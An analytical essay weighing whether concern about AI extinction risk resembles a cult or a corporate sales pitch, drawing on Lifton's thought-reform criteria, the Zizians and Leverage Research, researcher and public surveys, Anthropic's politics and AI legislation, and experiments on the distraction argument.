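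The comparison with Manson is bad because Manson controlled his followers and told them to kill. Yudkowsky condemned the attack and wrote that "only law can prevent extinction", and other AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned it too. A more careful critic could say that if you tell the public a few companies are about to kill everyone, you should expect some unstable reader to act on it. Yudkowsky also wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. He meant force by states to uphold a treaty, not violence by individuals, but a reader in crisis may miss that distinction.

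People who warn about AI risk therefore have a special reason to be careful about how they do it. Animal rights and anti-abortion campaigners have the same problem. But the problem arises because no leader controls the readers, which is nearly the opposite of how a cult works.

### What makes a group a cult?

Sociologists once used "cult" as a neutral term for a small religious group with unfamiliar beliefs. In the 1970s, and especially after more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died at Jonestown in 1978, the word came to mean a sinister group that controls its members. Many scholars now prefer "new religious movement". They think that calling a group a cult condemns it before anyone has studied it, and assumes a doubtful theory of brainwashing. The sociologist Eileen Barker, for example, studied the Unification Church, or "Moonies", in Britain, and her findings count against that theory.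 About nine in ten people who attended the church's residential workshops never joined, and most who did join left within two years.

Some psychologists who treat former members reply that a polite term makes real abuse harder to talk about. Both sides can at least agree to ask what a particular group does to its members. The best-known checklist comes from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed 40 people who had gone through "thought reform" in Communist China. In 1961 he described eight themes that their experiences had in common:

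1. Milieu control: the group controls what members read and hear, and whom they talk to.
2. Mystical manipulation: leaders stage experiences and pass them off as spontaneous signs of a higher purpose.
3. Demand for purity: everything is either pure or tainted, and members must keep striving for a perfection they can't reach.
4. Confession: members reveal their faults and private thoughts, which gives the group power over them.
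5. Sacred science: the central doctrine is beyond question and claims the authority of science.
6. Loaded language: stock phrases bring thinking to a halt.
7. Doctrine over person: when a member's own experience contradicts the doctrine, the member must be mistaken.
8. Dispensing of existence: the group decides who deserves to exist, and outsiders count for little or nothing.

Lifton set no cutoff, but he thought that the more fully a group showed these themes, the closer it came to what he called totalism. Many respectable institutions, including army boot camps and some monasteries, show a few of them. In later work on cults, he also looked at whether members worshipped a leader and whether the people at the top exploited them.

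### Leverage Research and the Zizians

Leverage Research, which the philosopher Geoff Anders founded in 2011, set out to improve the world by understanding the human mind. It ran two early conferences for effective altruists, and many of its staff lived and worked together. The original group broke up in 2019. In 2021 a former member, Zoe Curzi, published an account of long sessions in which colleagues probed one another's minds, pressure to keep quiet to outsiders, and a growing fear of mental "demons" that could pass from person to person. Some other former staff remember the group fondly, so her account doesn't represent everyone's experience. But what she described fits Lifton's themes of confession, milieu control and loaded language well, and Anders's theory of psychology played a role somewhat like that of a sacred science.

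The Zizians are a loose group around Ziz LaSota, who came to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to join the rationalists and effective altruists. Investigators have linked the group to six deaths: those of a landlord in California, a border agent in Vermont, a married couple in Pennsylvania, and two of the group's associates, one of whom died in a violent confrontation with the landlord and the other in one with border agents. Its members combine anarchism and militant veganism with a theory that the two halves of a brain can have different genders and conflicting aims. They reject the name and deny that they have a leader.

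They also tried to sleep with one half of the brain at a time, which in practice deprived them of sleep. After a member died by suicide in 2018, an anonymous rationalist blamed this practice. LaSota answered that the member hadn't done it correctly, a clear example of putting doctrine over the person. If the prosecutors are right about the killings, some members also treated other people's lives as disposable.

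The main murder cases haven't reached trial. At the start of 2026 seven members were in jail in three states, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026). One got out on bail in February, according to Scolforo and Whittle's *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* (2026). Federal prosecutors in Vermont want the death penalty for a defendant who has pleaded not guilty to murder, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense*. In June a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged another member with killing her parents, and the authorities don't think she acted alone, according to Ramer's *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*. A California trial over a 2022 attack on the landlord is due to start in January 2027.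 LaSota faces a federal gun prosecution in Maryland and will act as her own lawyer, as Fenton reported in November in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026).

Mainstream rationalists had distanced themselves from LaSota years before the killings. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, stopped inviting her after staff raised concerns, and in 2019 police arrested her and several others at a protest against one of its events. The Zizians are therefore a hostile offshoot, and treating them as typical would be unfair. But they learned much of their vocabulary from the community they turned against, and they aren't the only such group.

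In 2025 the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan published an article in the magazine *Asterisk* called "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?" It covers the Zizians, Leverage and a few other groups, including a Burning Man camp whose metaphysics came from a role-playing game. Brennan argues that rationalist writing seems to promise that people can learn to think far better than everyone else and so help save the world. Young people move to the Bay Area hoping to learn this and find that nobody can teach them. Some then join a small group whose leader says he can. The groups that went wrong tended to isolate themselves and spend huge amounts of time on one another's psychology, with little practical work to keep them in touch with reality.

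Nobody has measured how often destructive groups form among similarly young, clever, rootless people, so we can't say by how much the rationalists exceed the normal rate. Still, several such groups in about fifteen years is a lot for a community of this size, and Brennan's explanation suggests that the community's own ideas contributed.

### The rationalist community

Duncan (2026) makes the case against the community as a whole in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, written after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Duncan argues that the loudest warnings come from a single internet subculture, about twenty-five years old, whose alumni now staff the AI companies, the safety institutes and the foundations that fund safety research. He says the subculture has a history of abusive psychological experiments,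 race science and sympathy for autocracy, and notes that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction brought in many recruits. In 2023, *Time* and Bloomberg also reported on women who described sexual harassment and abuse in the overlapping rationalist and effective altruist scenes.

These complaints are serious, and some are relevant to Lifton's question about exploitation. They are more mixed as evidence of control over members' minds.

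Milieu control fits the movement least well. Anyone can read LessWrong, and some of its most popular posts attack the views of Yudkowsky, its founder. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a charity evaluator, posted a long critique of Yudkowsky's research institute, and readers voted it to the top of the site. Ten years later they did much the same for a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The main exception came in 2010, when Yudkowsky deleted a post about a future AI that would punish people who hadn't helped to create it. He then banned discussion of the idea for several years, but the ban mainly made the idea famous.

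Of Lifton's criteria, loaded language fits best. Rationalists talk about "updating their priors" (revising their beliefs), their "p(doom)" (the probability they give to catastrophe) and "infohazards" (ideas that harm whoever learns them). Surgeons and sailors have jargon too, but Lifton was concerned with phrases that end a discussion. Calling an idea an infohazard can do that, though asking for someone's p(doom) usually starts a discussion.

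Effective altruism makes a kind of demand for purity. If a few thousand dollars can save a child's life, then anyone who spends that much on a holiday could have saved a child instead, and some members have worn themselves out over such choices. The movement usually answers this with a pledge to give away 10% of one's income, a definite and reachable target, unlike the endless striving Lifton described. As for confession, some workshops encourage people to examine their motives in front of others. Duncan mentions former participants who describe workshops as coercive, so it harmed them, at least.

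The movement has no obvious sacred science that everyone must accept. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that the singularity would be a good thing and that people should help bring it about, but he later reversed his view. Members also don't treat people who disagree as worthless. Brennan told Religion News Service about going to parties that both sides attended, even though "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct".

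Nobody stops members from leaving. Émile Torres, once a transhumanist who wrote with some of that movement's leading figures, is now an "ardent apostate" who repeatedly attacks it in print. But the freedom to leave is weaker evidence against the cult charge than it seems, since most of the Moonies Barker studied left too. Leaving can also be hard. Someone in Berkeley may get a job, a room and a circle of friends from one network, and would risk losing all three by falling out with it. This world is also small. Karnofsky, for example, co-founded Open Philanthropy, a big funder of AI safety work, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic himself in 2025.

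Brennan wrote about "rationalist cults" for a magazine with roots in effective altruism and remains deeply involved in the community. This is stronger evidence against the charge, because cults don't usually publish criticism of themselves. Critics who repeat the charge see the rationalists as a sect, while most members see a large, argumentative group of friends with unusual beliefs and poor defences against manipulative people. The members' description fits the evidence better, although people who lived through one of the bad groups have good reason to use a harsher word.

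### Religious parallels on both sides

In December 2025, nearly five hundred people gathered in a Berkeley music hall for Secular Solstice, the rationalists' main annual ceremony. A choir of twenty-eight sang, and the chandeliers went out one by one. When the room was darkest, Raymond Arnold, who invented the ceremony and helps run LessWrong, told the audience he didn't think "we're gonna make it". Arnold has called himself a "village priest", and Duncan says the evening offered everything religions have traditionally offered.

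That seems right, but a religion isn't a cult. Lifton's "mystical manipulation" means passing off a staged experience as spontaneous, and a concert with a choir is plainly staged. Singing together in the dark isn't a sign of a cult either, since people do it on Christmas Eve.

Other critics see the parallel in the story rather than the ceremony. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) lists six stages of a typical end-times story, each with an AI version: a spoiled world (bodies and minds are flawed), a prophecy (superintelligence is coming), a time of trials (people lose their jobs), a threat to humanity's survival (a misaligned machine), a rescue (a few brilliant researchers solve the problem), and a utopia (humanity spreads to the stars).

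The pattern is so broad that it fits many real dangers. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. NASA rehearsed this in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changing its orbit, and hardly anyone calls planetary defence a cult. The AI story also differs from the pattern in that Thelot describes the catastrophe as a necessary step on the way to paradise, while Yudkowsky wants nobody to build the machine and says it would kill believers and unbelievers alike.

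People who look forward to superintelligence fit the pattern at least as well. In 2023, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority). Torres calls these movements together a "secular religion". Their promises include immortality, an end to suffering, a heaven among the stars and a kind of resurrection for people who have their bodies frozen. Torres also counts effective accelerationism, or e/acc, among them. Its supporters want AI development to go as fast as possible, and an early e/acc website included a promise "to preserve the light of technocapital". Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, compares the two camps to quarrelling denominations that both want to convert everyone else.

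The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that the TESCREAL idea is highly polemical and leaves out much of the history of AI. Brennan objects to being grouped with Andreessen, who expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. These are good reasons to doubt that the two camps share one religion. Brennan does admit that they resemble each other, though, and compares their dispute to the hostility between different kinds of Lutherans. An apocalyptic story is not enough to make a movement a cult, since some of the people who make the accusation tell one too.

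### What happens when a date passes?

Thelot points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. Critics of AI risk often expect people who believe in it to believe more strongly after a predicted date proves wrong, as cult members supposedly do.

That expectation comes largely from one book. In 1954 a Chicago-area woman, Dorothy Martin, announced that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues joined the group under cover. They reported in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that when no flood came, the believers who had waited together explained away the failure and began eagerly seeking converts. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people who have given up a lot for a belief will reinterpret the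 evidence before they admit their sacrifice was wasted.

In 2025 the researcher Thomas Kelly challenged this account with newly opened papers from Festinger's archive. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before the date, that most members soon gave up their beliefs, and that Martin herself recanted. The observers had also interfered with the group, in one case by posing as a spiritual authority. If Kelly is right, the small group that became the most famous example of believers doubling down actually fell apart. In other cases, the response was mixed. The American preacher William Miller predicted that Jesus would return in 1844. When that didn't happen, many of his followers left, while others founded what became the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

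Around 2000, Yudkowsky's institute expected the final stage of AI development between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. This hopeful prediction was wrong about the likely date. In 2025, a team of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over research within a few years. That December, they released a new model with later dates and explained what had changed.

Some have also put money on their views. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if hostile or indifferent AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano recorded their odds that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Two systems reached that standard in July 2025, which counted a little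 in Yudkowsky's favour.

A critic can fairly reply that the central prediction is much harder to disprove. If someone gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2040 and none happens, they can correctly say they always thought it unlikely, so that one outcome can't refute them. But the forecasters also make enough nearer-term predictions for other people to check their accuracy, which Martin's followers never did.

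### Does worrying about AI make someone a member?

Taken as a whole, the people concerned about AI show almost none of Lifton's themes. They have no common leader, no meetings and no confessions, and nobody controls what they read. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of companies that other people worried about AI want to shut down.

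A critic might still suspect that the worry hardly exists outside one subculture. Two surveys of AI researchers seem to give opposite answers. One comes from AI Impacts, the group where Katja Grace works. The other is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a University College London (UCL) survey of researchers who had recently published AI papers.

| | AI Impacts | O’Donovan and colleagues |
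|---|---|---|
| When researchers answered | 2024 | June and July 2024 |
| Sample | 1,580 AI researchers | 4,260 AI researchers, of whom 3,718 answered this question |
| Question | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment? | What one thing most worries you about AI? |
| Result | More than half said at least 10% | 3% named existential risk |

Both results can be true, because asking how likely something is differs from asking what worries people most. Of a hundred people who live near a river, fifty-five might put the chance of a serious flood in their lifetime at 10% or more. If we asked the same people for their biggest worry about their home, three might say flooding, while the rest mention the mortgage, the roof or the neighbours.

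The UCL figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Existential risk got 3.4%, but "alignment and control" got 4.0%, "advanced AI" 2.0%, unspecified "safety" 1.6% and human "disempowerment" 1.0%. An answer could fall into more than one category, so the five together cover at most 12%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". Even 12% is a small minority, though. Malicious use alone got 10.6% and misuse got 9.9%.

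The AI Impacts figure needs equally careful interpretation. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and someone who took that estimate seriously would probably not name misinformation as their main worry. Some respondents may expect the danger to be far off, or may prefer to worry about things they can change. Others may have picked a round number because they were asked for a number. In the group's previous survey, researchers gave answers 69 years apart to two questions that mean nearly the same thing. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but even odds that machines could fully automate every job by 2116.

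Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported other complaints about the previous survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, refused to take part because he thought many questions assumed the doomers' point of view. Others pointed out that AI Impacts gets money from effective altruists. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI risk, and that her colleagues disagree with one another more than outsiders think.

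O'Donovan and colleagues have a point of view too, since they describe existential risks as speculative and want policymakers to concentrate on present harms. Both teams also heard only from people who chose to answer. The UCL response rate was 7.6%, and about 14% of the people AI Impacts invited to its previous survey took part. Neither team asked respondents whether they belonged to the rationalist community. But in the UCL survey, 5% of researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't think so. We would expect this difference if concern follows from people's beliefs about the technology.

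Much of the public is worried too. In YouGov polls, 46% of Americans in April 2023 and 43% in June 2025 were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and one in ten were more excited than concerned. Polls can make a worry sound stronger than it is, and probably few of these people worry about it much. But 43% of American adults is more than 110 million people. Even if the rationalist community had 50,000 American members, which is probably an overestimate, it would include fewer than one in two thousand of those worried Americans.

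Rationalists may still have influenced what the others believe. Karanam thinks the language of existential risk has spread from a niche Silicon Valley ideology into the mainstream, and Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in building human-level AI. But people can take an idea from a subculture without joining it.

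## Are the warnings a sales pitch or a distraction?

People who don't think AI safety is a cult may still think it is good for business. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow calls worrying about intelligent machines "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy" in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026). *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Philip Ball, describes extinction by AI as "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Diana Wallens thinks the warnings hide a reactionary political project. In *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It* (2026), she asks, if extinction is imminent, "why are these companies refusing to shut down their AI systems ..."

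Critics like these explain the warnings by what AI companies gain from them. They have suggested three possible gains, and each should leave traces that we can look for:

- The warnings might advertise the product, since an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to do your accounts. We would then expect them to come mostly from people with AI to sell, and to begin once those people had something to sell.
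- They might lead to regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Frightened legislators might let only a few big companies build AI. We would then expect the companies that warn to support laws that hurt their rivals more than themselves.
- They might distract people from harms that AI does now, such as biased decisions, fraud and lost jobs. We would then expect people who hear about extinction to care less about those harms, or governments and donors to neglect them.

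A belief can be useful to a company and also true, so even if companies warn about AI risk because the warnings benefit them, that wouldn't show that AI is safe.

### Did the warnings come before the companies?

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Scott Alexander, 2026) uses Dario Amodei's history to argue that the cynical explanations are "clearly false". In October 2013 Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the danger of superintelligence. He didn't work in the technology industry at the time, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't open until 2015 and 2021. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared a race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. Similarly, Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine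 intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Alexander also points to scientists with no AI company to promote. Three researchers shared the 2018 Turing Award for the methods behind today's AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, began campaigning the same year. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Three people are a tiny sample, and Alexander overstates the independence of Hinton, who worked for Google until he resigned. But many academic researchers also said in surveys that they take the risk seriously, and the advertising explanation doesn't account for their concern.

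Some people have risked a lot of money to warn about AI. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Alan Turing predicted in 1951, when nobody had an AI product to sell, that machines would at some stage take control. This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger, but weaker evidence against the milder suspicion that people who sincerely believe the warnings also find them good for business. Anyone who expects AI to be the most powerful technology in history has reason both to fear it and to invest in it. We should therefore expect many founders of AI companies to be worried, even if none planned to profit from saying so.

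### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 7 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving Anthropic because AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought staff at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that staff at Anthropic had, but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe.

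This would be very odd advertising, because Coxon was telling everyone that Anthropic was reckless while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares.

Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar message on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the post's reach mostly to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year and were ready to hear bad news about AI. Lichtenberg adds that people often find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. So we can learn little about whether Coxon was right from the size of his audience.

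Philip Ball complains more generally that journalists assumed the people who build AI must know best, and asked too little about where their claims came from. He also thinks technology leaders have told the story of their own dangerous genius so often that they now believe it. Coxon's sincerity doesn't refute this, because Ball's explanation doesn't require anyone to be lying. But the explanation only works if the story came from the industry, and Ball himself mentions earlier warnings from outside it, by Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking.

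### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "yet races to build it first". They called the company "not a safe AI company" and accused it of weakening its safety pledges.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The people who signed it agree on very little else. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, while Steven Pinker doubts the danger. Émile Torres signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, one of the movements Torres attacks. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that Nobel, Turing and Fields prizewinners also signed.

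If fear of extinction mainly served Anthropic, we would expect the most frightened people to be on its side. Many once were, but *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how some of the company's former allies in AI safety now treat it as a threat. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

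However, the signers also accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They therefore accept part of the advertising explanation, although many of them think the danger is real. These views are compatible because a company can use a real danger to sell its products, as Volvo has done for decades by reminding people of car crashes.

### What supports the suspicion

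Anthropic has a lot of money at stake. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay about the dangers of AI. Seventeen days later, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls the essay "a pitch deck too", because it tells investors that AI is the most consequential technology in history and that Anthropic is the responsible company, and both are reasons to buy. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion by the end of its first day on the stock market in November.

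The seventeen days are weak evidence by themselves. A company that issues a warning every month will always have issued one shortly before a funding round, and investors usually negotiate deals of that size over a much longer period. The warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence too, because American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks. The New Republic's argument about what investors hear is better, because an essay can be sincere and still raise the share price.

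Wallens's question about why the companies don't stop is harder to answer. Samuel Marks, the other senior Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon, cited commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors would carry on. The second reason makes sense if stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone worse. It is also very convenient, because every company in the race can say the same about the others.

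That excuse does not apply to a rule that would stop everyone at once. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) reports that six Anthropic employees, four from OpenAI and five from Google DeepMind had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. Of the heads of the eight companies it checked, only Peng Zhang of the Chinese company Z.ai had signed. An executive might have other reasons not to sign, such as doubting that anyone could enforce a ban, but one who says he continues only because of the race should be more eager than most to support a way to end it.

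In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a wider pattern of companies taking on military work they once broadly prohibited. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of slowing AI development. But a company gives up much less by asking for ways to slow down than by actually slowing down.

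Other people doubt the warnings because researchers give them so calmly. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, accepts that safety researchers mean what they say, but finds it very strange to announce a substantial chance of human extinction in a measured post with charts. He thinks anyone else who believed it would be losing their mind. The calm tone explains why people suspect insincerity, but it isn't good evidence of it. Cancer doctors and nuclear planners also learn to discuss terrible things calmly, because panicking would make them worse at their jobs.

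Sincere warnings can also work as advertising. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus accuses people who kept saying that human-level AI was close of speeding it up when they wanted to slow it down. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky's influence supports the claim. Marcus is criticizing how these people campaign, and his criticism would be most worrying if they were right about the danger.

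### Which laws did the companies want?

In the essay where he called AI risk a cult, Marc Andreessen compared people who warn about it to the "Baptists and bootleggers" who backed Prohibition. The Baptists sincerely thought alcohol was wicked, while the bootleggers wanted to sell it illegally. He cast the heads of AI companies as bootleggers who wanted the government to protect them from competition. A month earlier, Altman had given this view some support by asking the Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems.

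Bootleggers should then support the laws when they arrive. The companies' record on three American state laws is mixed:

| Law | Main requirements | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Safety testing for the most expensive models, protection for whistleblowers | Elon Musk, about 120 current and former AI company employees | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft |
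| California's SB 53 (signed in 2025) | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents | Anthropic | Silicon Valley business groups |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed in 2025) | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents | A political network with Anthropic's backing supported its co-author | A political network with money from OpenAI's president opposed its co-author |

OpenAI said in a letter that SB 1047 would slow progress and that the federal government should handle AI regulation, according to The Verge. Google, Meta and Microsoft sent lawmakers long letters against the bill, as Local News Matters (2024) reported, and opponents said that the cost of compliance could cripple startups. Anthropic obtained amendments, including one under which a company would face no punishment unless its model harmed the public, according to Fortune (2024). Amodei then wrote that the bill's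 benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but the company never formally supported it. About 120 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did endorse the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

OpenAI's behaviour counts against the regulatory capture explanation. The company warned about extinction, asked for regulation in general and then fought a particular law. This looks more like advertising, or ordinary corporate reluctance to be regulated, than a plan to shut out rivals.

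The laws would also have been a poor way to keep small companies out. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A startup with ten employees would be exempt from most of the requirements. It might still have suffered indirectly, for example if SB 1047 had led Meta to stop releasing the free models that startups build on.

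Anthropic fits the charge of regulatory capture better because it did support regulation. According to a California State Senate press release, SB 53 turned safety commitments the big companies had already made into law. Such a law adds little work for a careful company and makes less careful rivals do what it already does. Legislators also weakened the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and the new maximum is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading. But a company that sincerely wanted every developer to publish a safety plan would also have supported SB 53, so we can't infer Anthropic's motive from its support.

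The dispute over open-weight models fits the capture explanation more closely. Anyone can download these models and run them without paying the company that made them, so they compete with Anthropic's paid service. In July 2026 the head of the chipmaker Nvidia led an open letter urging the government not to restrict them. Google and OpenAI signed, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to decline. Critics accused it of quietly lobbying for restrictions. Amodei answered that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to The State of AI. Restrictions would help Anthropic commercially, but they would also appeal to anyone who fears that criminals will download a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

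Election spending shows the same split in the industry. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in 2026, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit connected with it, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic stipulated that its gift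 couldn't pay for election campaigns.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Much of the AI industry spends heavily to prevent regulation, so the industry has no common plan to use fear to shape regulation in its favor. Anthropic does spend money on promoting rules that might benefit it, and the Center for AI Safety accuses it of also lobbying to weaken safety bills. A company that wants some regulation, but not too much, could do both.

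### Do people who hear about extinction forget other harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction claim in 2024 on 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

The researchers had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter if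 they happened.

The table gives the average change in people's ratings after they read the extinction headlines, compared with the control group. The p-value, corrected for the number of tests, is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
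| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, but not consistently less worried about anything else. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the last row, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and didn't appear again in the third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect in that experiment between about −0.2 and +0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction but not with one as large as the first test suggested. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

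This is good evidence about the immediate effect of a few headlines, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. Rating scales also make it easy to report high concern about everything, because someone can give both extinction and fraud a nine out of ten.

American votes on data centres are a rougher test over a longer period. Coxon's warning reached its huge audience in September 2026, and in November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Other things affected those votes, such as electricity bills, but two months of headlines about extinction hadn't made people forget the local problems AI causes.

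### Funding and legislative time

Money and political attention are scarcer than worry. A senator can fear both extinction and fraud, but can't attend two hearings at once.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs the Distraction Argument in a form that covers these institutions:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, allows companies to turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
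2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. So it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The argument is valid, but the paper finds little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products, and did so by playing down the risks. As for politicians, California's governor signed several deepfake bills in the same period that he vetoed SB 1047. The paper also says that funding for AI ethics organisations has continued. It concludes that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", though it allows that there may be some trade-offs. One of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in that conclusion.

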